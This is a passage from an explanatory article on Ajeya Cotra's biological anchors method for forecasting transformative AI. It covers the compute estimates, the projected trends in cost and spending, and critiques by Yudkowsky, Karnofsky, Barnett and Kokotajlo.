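Cotra made a second adjustment for an economic reason. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, several companies could have trained a transformative model by 2020, and it would have been worth far more than it cost. Cotra therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10²³ and 10²⁷, especially near the bottom of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10²⁸. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10%, and the others lost less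 than 5% each.

The economic argument is strong for a training run that costs about $1 million, as AlphaStar's did, but weaker near the top of the range, where a run would have cost $10 billion. A company might not risk that much on an unproven idea, even one that would have worked. Cotra's adjustment allows for this by falling to zero at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Cotra thought one of two unlikely things would probably have to happen for the lifetime anchor to be right. First, a model with a horizon of only a few seconds might be enough, even if it took at most 1/10,000 as much compute to run as the central estimate. Second, researchers might quickly find a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data than past trends suggest it would need.

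### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor assumes that finding a transformative model would take about as much computation as nature used to produce people, starting with the first animals that had neurons. Those animals lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra multiplied this by the computation that all nervous systems perform in an average second:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

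The estimates of the number of animals and their computing power are both based on nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, which suggests roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s.

Astral Codex Ten calls it bizarre to assume that all animals are nematodes, but accepts the step for a rough upper limit. Nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's roughly 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, perform 7 × 10²⁴, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none. Adding every large-brained animal might double the total, a small change in a figure this uncertain.

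The worms' contribution to human intelligence is much less clear. Nearly all of them left no human descendants, and their numbers depended on the available food and space, not on how many animals were needed for intelligence to evolve. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about Australia's marsupials, whose evolution was surely unnecessary for human intelligence. An engineer could simulate smaller populations, test the animals more directly than nature did, and leave less to luck.

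AlphaStar gives an idea of how much less computation engineers might need than evolution did. Its training run used about as much computation as all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably similar to tiny jellyfish.

### The missing environment

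Cotra's calculation covers only neurons, but a computer that reran evolution would also have to simulate the environment in which animals evolve, including weather, food and other animals. Jennifer Lin and Nuño Sempere both raised this objection, and Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) reviewed it along with several others in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

The computation needed depends on how detailed the simulated world has to be. A computer that can run the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running it for all of evolution would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Running an atmospheric simulation on a supercomputer for the same period would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

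But one small game world could not hold 10²¹ animals. Suppose the simulation divides the Earth's surface into squares ten metres wide, each with a graphics chip that performs 10¹² FLOP/s. The chips, about 5 × 10¹² of them, would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s in total, half as much as the neurons, so they would hardly change the estimate. But if every nematode needed 10¹¹ FLOP/s for its own surroundings, the total would rise to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

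At the high end, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom in 10 billion people and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second, this takes 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary, think one FLOP per atom is much too low, and doubt that every atom in every person mattered for the development of intelligence. Nobody has shown how little detail a rerun of evolution would need, though few people would expect it to need this much. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the simplest world that could produce intelligent life, but gave up after about 15 hours.

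Ege Erdil instead started from the Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, would allow at most 10⁴⁷ erasures a year with that energy at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space. Erdil then lowered the figure by about eleven orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer, each FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use much more energy than the minimum, and most of the energy plays no part in evolution. This leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

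That is 10,000 times Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt then replaced the physical limit with the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation, which lowered the estimate to 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP respectively. They treat both as upper limits, since most organisms probably process information less efficiently than people do. But they acknowledge that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. An energy budget therefore limits how much computation evolution performed, but not how much a computer would need to imitate it.

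### Was evolution lucky?

Observers can only exist on planets where intelligence evolved, so they would find it in their own history even if it was extremely rare. If Earth was lucky, a rerun with the same amount of computation would probably fail, and engineers would have to try many times. In Ahuja and Schmidt's review, Erdil puts the correction at zero to six orders of magnitude, which would raise the evolution anchor to as much as 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

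The size of the correction depends on when the unlikely steps happened. In the model Erdil used, they are spread roughly evenly through the history of life, and the last one would have come about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the past 10 million years, they were not among the unlikely steps, and no correction is needed.

Other critics think the anchor is too high and should get less weight. Marius Hobbhahn argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and proposed cutting the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Cotra agreed that engineers could probably improve on evolution but left the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for computation the estimate left out, such as the workings of DNA in the earliest animals.

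### Medians and weights

Cotra gave each anchor a weight, meaning the probability that it best describes the least computation that could train a transformative model with 2020 methods:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
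| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution | – | 10% |

Some summaries of the report give different figures. Epoch AI gives medians of 10³² for the short horizon, 10³⁷ for the long horizon and 10³³ for the genome, and swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Astral Codex Ten rounds the three neural-network medians to 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that released the report, Cotra warned that the estimates were "very much in flux", which may explain some of the differences.

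Cotra weighted the anchors in order, starting with evolution, which requires the most computation. It allows for nearly twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. Cotra saw little reason to be confident that this much would be insufficient, and so put a 90% probability on that amount or less being enough, while accepting that 75% would also be defensible.

The long-horizon network was Cotra's cautious default, because it assumes a brain-sized model, ordinary scaling and no shortcuts. Cotra put 80% on that anchor, or one requiring less compute, being enough, though a sceptic could reasonably say about a third. The three anchors requiring the least compute got a combined 35%. The medium horizon got most of the remaining 45%, because Cotra thought the shortcuts were more likely to cut the default horizon by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six.

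In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), David Roodman questions whether the anchors should be treated as competing hypotheses. A person learns with a brain that evolution produced, and similarly, each training run is part of a longer search in which researchers try different designs. Roodman would put both levels into one model, so that the total computation depends on the number of designs and the computation needed to train each one. By Cotra's figures, for example, evolution used as much computation as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes. If researchers needed to try only a million designs, each using one lifetime's computation, the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP.

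A commenter replied that the weights express uncertainty about what the first transformative system will look like. This works well for the three neural-network anchors, because short-horizon and long-horizon networks are different possible systems and it makes sense to give each a probability. Roodman's point is stronger against treating lifetime learning and evolution as alternatives, since every human brain is the product of both.

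The weights also limit how much an objection to one anchor can change the forecast. Raising the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP affects only the high end of the distribution, whereas moving weight between the short and long horizons shifts the middle. The cumulative weight, starting from the lowest anchor, is 35% through the genome anchor and 65% through the medium horizon. The anchors' distributions overlap, but the combined median should be near the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that much computation would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, several thousand times the annual output of the world economy.

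## How does the method turn a requirement into a date?

Nobody could have paid $300 quadrillion for a training run in 2020, so the date depends on how quickly the cost falls and budgets grow. Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100, each with a rate and a limit:

| Trend | Starting value | Rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Training requirement with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 100-fold to 100,000-fold reduction |
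| Cheaper computation | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | Price halves every 2.5 years | 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar |
| Bigger budgets | $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025 | Spending doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's output |

Cotra considered these numbers much less settled than the training requirement and encouraged readers to put their own into a spreadsheet.

### Better algorithms

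The algorithmic rate is based mainly on one study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it performed as well as AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the six results fit a halving of the required computation every 16 months. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved at a similar rate, halving its solving time on fixed hardware every 13 months for 21 years.

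Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would reduce the training requirement more slowly for a transformative model than for image classification, which has a clear score that many researchers can try to improve directly. Nobody can do this for a model that doesn't exist yet, so its requirement would have to fall as a by-product of work on other tasks. Halving it might also take separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" in how large the adjustment should be. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, also quotes Cotra's warning that algorithmic progress had received the least thought of the forecasting model's four main components.

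The rates and limits differ by anchor, because an anchor with a low requirement leaves less room for improvement:

| Anchor | Halving time | Largest reduction | Median FLOP at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 10³⁴ |
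| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10³⁶ |

Cotra rounded the medians, so the short-horizon figure is not exactly a hundredth of the 2020 figure. The spreadsheet also lowers the probability that none of the anchors is high enough, from 10% to 3% by 2100, to allow for a breakthrough that makes an impossibly expensive problem feasible.

Over several decades, the limit on how far the computing requirement can fall can matter more than how fast it falls. A 1,000-fold reduction takes about ten halvings, which is 20 years at Cotra's rate for the medium horizon and 13 years at the rate Hernandez and Brown found. If the requirement can fall no further than that, both rates give the same requirement after 20 years.

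### Cheaper computation

The 2.5-year halving time for prices is a compromise between the trends of two periods. Until the mid-2000s, the computation a dollar bought doubled every one to two years, roughly in line with Moore's law, the trend towards more transistors on a chip. From 2008 to 2018 it doubled every three to four years. Cotra thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but was reluctant to extend ten years of data over half a century. The faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology. A technical adviser also told Cotra that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, improved on the V100 enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

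Moving data accounted for 70–80% of the cost of a graphics chip, and Cotra estimated that designs with memory closer to the processor could cut total costs threefold. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could bring the gain to sixfold. But the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is more than six orders of magnitude above the 2025 value, so most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere. Cotra expected some of it to come from unforeseen advances in silicon and some from new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing.

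Cotra thought these estimates were the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken". People in the chip industry regularly write detailed price forecasts, but Cotra had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts. The projection seemed most solid up to about 2040 and much more doubtful after that.

### Bigger budgets

Cotra guessed that companies had already carried out unpublished training runs costing $2–8 million, two to eight times as much as AlphaStar's. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would mean doubling the largest budget about every six months. Cotra believed this matched the recent pace and that companies such as Google could afford it.

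Cotra set the growth rate of spending after 2025 by estimating what a company could spend on a transformative model by 2040. The largest technology companies had $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion. If one of them could borrow 10–50% of its market value, it would have another $100–500 billion. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the whole project to 2 to 10 times the cost of the final training run, so Cotra allowed $100 billion for that run. For spending to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it must double every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two.

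The 1% limit is based on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost an average of about 0.3% of US output a year over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 0.9% a year over its four peak years. Cotra considered using a share of world output instead, but would have chosen a smaller percentage because global cooperation is harder. With US output of about $20 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3% a year, spending would reach the limit in about 2042 and could then grow only as fast as the economy.

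### From three trends to a probability

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon requirement with 2020 methods. To get a probability for a later year, the model lowers each anchor's whole distribution by the algorithmic progress expected by then. It then finds the share of each distribution that is affordable and combines the shares using the anchors' weights:

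probability = sum of (anchor's weight × share of its distribution that is affordable)

In 2050, spending would be about $485 billion and a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer could afford 2 × 10³² FLOP. That is more than the lowered medians for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, which have a combined weight of 65%, but less than those for the long-horizon and evolution anchors. If each anchor were a single number, the probability that a developer could afford the required computation in 2050 would be 65%.

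The model's actual result is about 47%, because each anchor covers a wide range. The affordable amount exceeds the medium-horizon median by less than a factor of ten, so much of that anchor's distribution is still unaffordable. The model also slows each trend as it approaches its limit, which the hand calculation leaves out.

The full calculation gives about an 8% chance that the computation for TAI is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, but does not reach 90% this century. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra's more aggressive assumptions gave a median of about 2040, and the more conservative ones gave about 2090. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

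The curve flattens late in the century because algorithmic and price gains reach their limits. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* has algorithmic gains ending after about 45 years and price gains after about 50. The evolution anchor shows the effect most clearly. At its limit it needs 10³⁶ FLOP, which costs $1 trillion at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. One percent of US output would reach $1 trillion in about 2075, but the gradual slowdown near the limits moves the anchor's median to about 2090. After that, affordable computation grows by only 3% a year, so another tenfold increase would take 78 years.

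Cotra thought the model probably overstates the chance of TAI in the first few years, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it even if the computation were affordable. More than 50 years out, the model probably understates the chance, because researchers will have had time to find other routes. Cotra told Filan that this uncertainty was considerable, but smaller than the 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty already in the model.

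Karnofsky thought the forecast was more likely to be too late than too early. One reason is that AI less capable than TAI could earn money for larger training runs and help researchers design better chips. Cotra's fixed trends leave out both effects.

The same arithmetic works when the requirement comes from another source. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also lets users adjust the trends in investment, hardware and algorithms, but it estimates the computation needed from scaling laws instead of biology.

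### What happens with other forecasters' inputs?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided values for the three trends from people who had not set out to test Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on various existential risks. Hadshar and the institute matched three of its questions to Cotra's inputs. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each one:

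| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of training requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Hadshar uses 2.5 years for Cotra's spending trend, although the reasoning in Cotra's report leads to two. Cotra had also raised the price-performance figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2022.)

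With the superforecasters' medians and Cotra's training requirement, the date moves back by about four decades:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

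Spending makes the largest difference. At the superforecasters' rates, the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $275 million and use about 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra's inputs allow about 10,000 times as much computation, mostly because the budget is more than 1,000 times larger. The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress closes only part of the gap, because the spreadsheet keeps Cotra's limits. When Hadshar slowed their algorithmic rate to a halving every 2.7 years, to allow for the difference between image recognition and TAI, the results barely changed.

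Many of the tournament's forecasters estimated future spending by taking the cost of a large training run at the time, around $10 million, and multiplying it by a modest amount. Cotra instead worked backwards from what companies could afford if they expected a transformative model. By 2023, the largest known run had cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024, though much less than Cotra's $1 billion.

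Their price forecasts have problems too. Forecasters were asked for a chip's retail price, while Cotra's 2022 figure allowed for two- to threefold discounts for large buyers. Many forecasters also relied on an out-of-date Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available. The later median is therefore better evidence of how sensitive the model is to spending and prices than of when TAI will arrive.

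The 2090 date also doesn't reflect the superforecasters' own view. Their inputs imply a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but their own median probability was 3.75%, with TAI defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous high by more than 15%. Most of this gap must come from something other than the three trends. The superforecasters may have expected a higher training requirement, doubted that affordable computation would lead to TAI, or doubted that TAI would cause such rapid growth.

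### How much does uncertainty in the trends matter?

Cotra used a wide distribution for the training requirement but a single best guess for each rate and limit. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), argued that this makes the final range of dates too narrow, since nobody knows the price of computing in 2060. Cotra's aggressive and conservative versions show the effect of different assumptions, but the main result does not include that uncertainty.

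Barnett also thought the price forecast was too optimistic. By one estimate, prices had halved every 3.5 years over the previous decade, and growth in supercomputer performance had slowed as well. Barnett gave only a 20% chance that the price trend would speed up over the next 20 years and keep that pace for another 30.

Later data fit Cotra's rate better. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips commonly used in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones of each period. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years is about halfway between the two. Her assumption that this rate will last for 50 years is harder to defend.

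A commenter who works in the chip industry gave Barnett one reason to doubt it. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued from 2020, when a new factory cost $17 billion, one factory would cost the world's annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each factory also produces far more than it used to, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady, and that companies could build smaller factories and accept slower progress. The first commenter thought smaller factories would be much less efficient.

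An error in the rate at which computation gets cheaper would shift a mid-century date by years rather than decades. If prices halved every 3.5 years after 2025, developers would have to wait until about 2059 for the computation they could afford in 2050 at Cotra's rate. If prices halved every 2.07 years, they could afford it by about 2046. An error of the same size matters more later, when algorithms have reached their limits and spending grows only with the economy.

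One reply to Barnett pointed out that more uncertainty about the trends should widen the distribution, raising the probability of TAI by 2030 as well as after 2100. Assuming slower hardware progress, as Barnett prefers, pushes the forecast later, but uncertainty about the rate does not do so by itself.

Before 2020, Barnett had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's report did little to change that. Even without the extra uncertainty, the published forecast is almost as broad, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 90% chance only after 2100. Barnett thought the report was useful evidence against forecasts that put AI centuries away, though few of the people he had talked to gave those forecasts much weight.

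## Can biology say anything about when AI will arrive?

Barnett's complaint was about the trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the biological starting point itself. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", Yudkowsky argues with an imaginary Moravec and then with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. Taken out of the dialogue, the argument has four premises:

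1. Brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs.
2. The computation AI needs depends on how much people know about building it. Nobody can graph that knowledge, or work out how much computation each level of it would require.
3. A new paradigm, meaning a different way of building AI and not just a refinement of the current one, can cut the requirement by far more than a smooth trend in algorithmic progress allows.
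4. Earlier forecasts of this kind failed, and people who corrected one mistake went on to make a similar one.

Yudkowsky concludes that a biological estimate should not influence anyone's forecast, even as the middle of a very wide range. He also thinks 2050 is too late, but presents this as a separate opinion.

### Twenty watts

The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about the difference.

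As an example of the difference, he notes that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does at a glance can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one more easily than the reverse. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that a skilled enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain. The people who build the first AGI may know much less than that designer, so their AGI could need more or less computation than a brain.

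In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also from 2021, Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had shown insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect. He thinks computation meets the equivalent conditions. The scaling laws are good evidence for the first, but the animal comparison behind the second is much looser. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, could not work out what it meant for DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee.

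Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The scientist reasons that the Moon travels through space, so ships will too once they are as large as the Moon, which he thinks is about 350 kilometres wide (a tenth of the real figure). The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length roughly every 18 years. Matching the Moon would take about 10.8 doublings, so he predicts space travel in 2052. Alexander picked the numbers to reach Cotra's date, but the scientist's real mistake is to measure length, which does not help a ship leave the Earth.

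Computation differs from length because it can substitute for knowledge. With enough of it, a programmer with no good ideas could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. Better ideas reduce the computation needed. The possibility of such brute force is a good reason to think some finite amount of computation would be enough for transformative AI, but it gives little support to any particular figure below the evolution anchor.

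### Do new paradigms fit a smooth trend?

Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the training requirement every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky tested a similar rate by applying it to past progress. OpenAI built GPT-2 on the transformer, a network design from 2017. At Cotra's rate, methods that predate the transformer should match GPT-2 with about twice the computation. Methods from 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computation used by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016.

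Yudkowsky doubts that either is true. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The leading entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models. Its designers could not simply train one much larger model, because they had no standard way to turn far more computation into far better predictions.

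Christiano's comparison of old and new chess programs helps quantify this disagreement. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it would have needed less than a thousandth. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software. But 1995 software could hardly match a 2015 program at all, because the old methods stop improving long before they reach that level.

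The value of better algorithms therefore depends on the level of performance wanted. Hernandez and Brown measured the computing needed to match a classifier from 2012, which is like asking how little computing a modern program would need to win in 1995. Cotra needed to know how much computing it would take to reach a level that no program had reached, so the 44-fold improvement that Hernandez and Brown found may be a poor guide. Yudkowsky's criticism seems right on this point.

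New paradigms may still depend on computation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, pointed out that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of people working on AI by only a few. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have the hardware to test them. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm benefits from more computation only up to some point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. If both are right, new paradigms are part of the reason growth in computation has kept producing better AI.

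Vanessa Kosoy was suspicious of one part of this, the requirement that a smooth relation between computation and performance persist across very different algorithms, because nobody had explained why it should. Karnofsky relied on a shorter record, the previous decade, in which neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs. He therefore saw no reason to expect confidently that something else would replace them by 2040. Alexander judged in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by early 2026.

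### Always thirty years away

In 1988, Moravec predicted that supercomputers would perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, enough by his estimate to match the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. The usual explanation is that he left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky replies that Moravec could not have known to include it, because most AI programs of the time had no long training phase, and that Cotra likewise could not know what a forecaster in 2050 would think was missing from her estimate.

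Forecast dates for human-level AI also follow a suspicious pattern. Yudkowsky cites a rule, attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that forecasts always put it thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule. Yudkowsky suspects that an author can get whatever date sounds reasonable from a model with enough uncertain inputs.

The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, and it did not match the law well. The line implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than thirty years away. The match improved after he removed every forecast of a date beyond 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast then put AI 25 years away.

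Alexander changed several inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of output, lowered economic growth to 2%, and assumed slower progress in hardware and faster progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This suggests that the mid-century estimate does not depend on any single input, but the test was fairly weak because some of the changes pushed the date in opposite directions.

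Karnofsky thinks Moravec's record is better than it looks. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 will have been closer than the view of the many people who thought it too remote to consider, and an earlier arrival would make his prediction look better still. But anyone who had guessed "a few decades" without studying the retina would have done about as well, so Karnofsky's argument supports the prediction more than the method behind it.

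### Does an upper bound support a median of 2052?

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), agrees with many of the objections. He thinks transformative AI is unlikely to come from training one giant model by brute-force trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work until some combination of them automates enough research.

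The brute-force approach is still useful as a bound on how late transformative AI will arrive. If it would work, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper approach by the time it is affordable. Climate scientists arrive at a best guess about temperature by trying to include every major influence on it. Karnofsky doesn't think Cotra's method does this for AI, since it leaves out obvious influences such as the difficulty of finding training data.

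The argument can be written as an inequality. If the chance that the route works is independent of when it becomes affordable, and nothing else causes a delay, then:

P(TAI by a given year) ≥ P(the route works) × P(the route is affordable by then)

Cotra's model gives a 50% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI (TAI) will be affordable by 2052. If this route to TAI is certain to work, the chance of TAI by 2052 is at least 50%, so 2052 is only an upper bound on the median date. If the route has only an 80% chance of working, that minimum falls to 40%, and the median could be later than 2052.

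To reach that date, Cotra also judged that routes to transformative AI that need less computing would roughly cancel out delays from other causes, and called the result "a rough central estimate". This judgement may be reasonable, but neither the brain nor evolution provides evidence for it.

Karnofsky made a similar adjustment. He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects he would translate into a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof. He also gave the range of probabilities he could sympathise with:

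| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges reflect what a bound can provide better than a single year would. They rule out confident claims that TAI is centuries away, but are consistent with very different views about the next few decades.

Yudkowsky rejected even the bound, because he doubted the route would work. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably be enough. Whether the bound holds depends mostly on which of them is right about this.

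Yudkowsky raises a tension in his own position in the dialogue. If the route might fail, Cotra's date could be too early as well as too late, so he has less reason to call it an overestimate. He concedes some of this but still argues that the method reveals very little and that his own view of AI implies an earlier date. For readers who insist on biological anchors, he suggests treating evolution and a single brain as the two ends of a scale. Someone who knew nothing about minds would have to repeat evolution, and each advance in knowledge moves the computing requirement closer to what one brain uses.

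Alexander finds the objection strong. Moravec's forecast was too early because the paradigm that replaced the one he knew needed much more computation. Yudkowsky has to argue that the next paradigm will need less.

### Birds and planes

Aircraft are a test of whether biology can help predict when an invention will arrive. Yudkowsky uses them as an example of how hard such predictions are, since many people expected heavier-than-air flight but nobody reliably predicted that it would arrive in 1903. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that a simple comparison with birds would have given roughly the right decade.

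Kokotajlo compares engines with bird muscle by their power-to-weight ratio, the power produced per kilogram. He guessed that flight became possible when engines matched bird muscle, then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant collected figures for other engines, which showed the ratio rising over time and reaching that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that the timing depended on engines.

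In 1900, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and engineers did not understand, such as soaring without flapping and staying stable. Aeroplanes did not need all of these abilities, and engineers soon managed the ones they did need. A more powerful engine also makes a working design easier to find. If engines were a hundred times more powerful for their weight, a crude frame with a rotor at each end could fly. Even that engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, so a good design is still necessary. Kokotajlo expects larger networks and longer training to make working AI designs easier to find in the same way.

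He then argues that the brain would look much as it does now even if a simple network ten times its size were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would expose the child to predators for longer. Natural selection would therefore favour a smaller brain full of instincts and specialised parts, even if a large, simple one could do the same work. People would find the brain complicated whether or not AI was easy to build, so its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

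A sceptic can still make the argument work by showing both that AI needs some particular property of the brain and that researchers will not soon find a way to supply it. Kokotajlo's example is learning from little data, the ability behind Cotra's case for a long horizon. An AI that learns slowly could hardly run a company, because conditions would change before it had seen enough examples. If larger networks still learn too slowly after several more orders of magnitude of computation, TAI may be decades away. Kokotajlo considers this a good argument but was not persuaded, partly because someone in 1895 could have said much the same about the energy efficiency of birds.

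The flight case weakens Yudkowsky's first premise, because the comparison with birds seems to have worked even though planes use power very differently. But Kokotajlo already knew which quantity mattered. A forecaster who had chosen energy used per kilometre would have predicted planes far too late, because planes are still less efficient than birds. Forecasters who compare AI with the brain by computation instead of watts are making the same kind of choice, before anybody knows which quantity matters. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of other inventions with an obvious natural counterpart. If the case generalises, it favours the lifetime anchor, which would put TAI much earlier than 2052.

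### When does averaging help?

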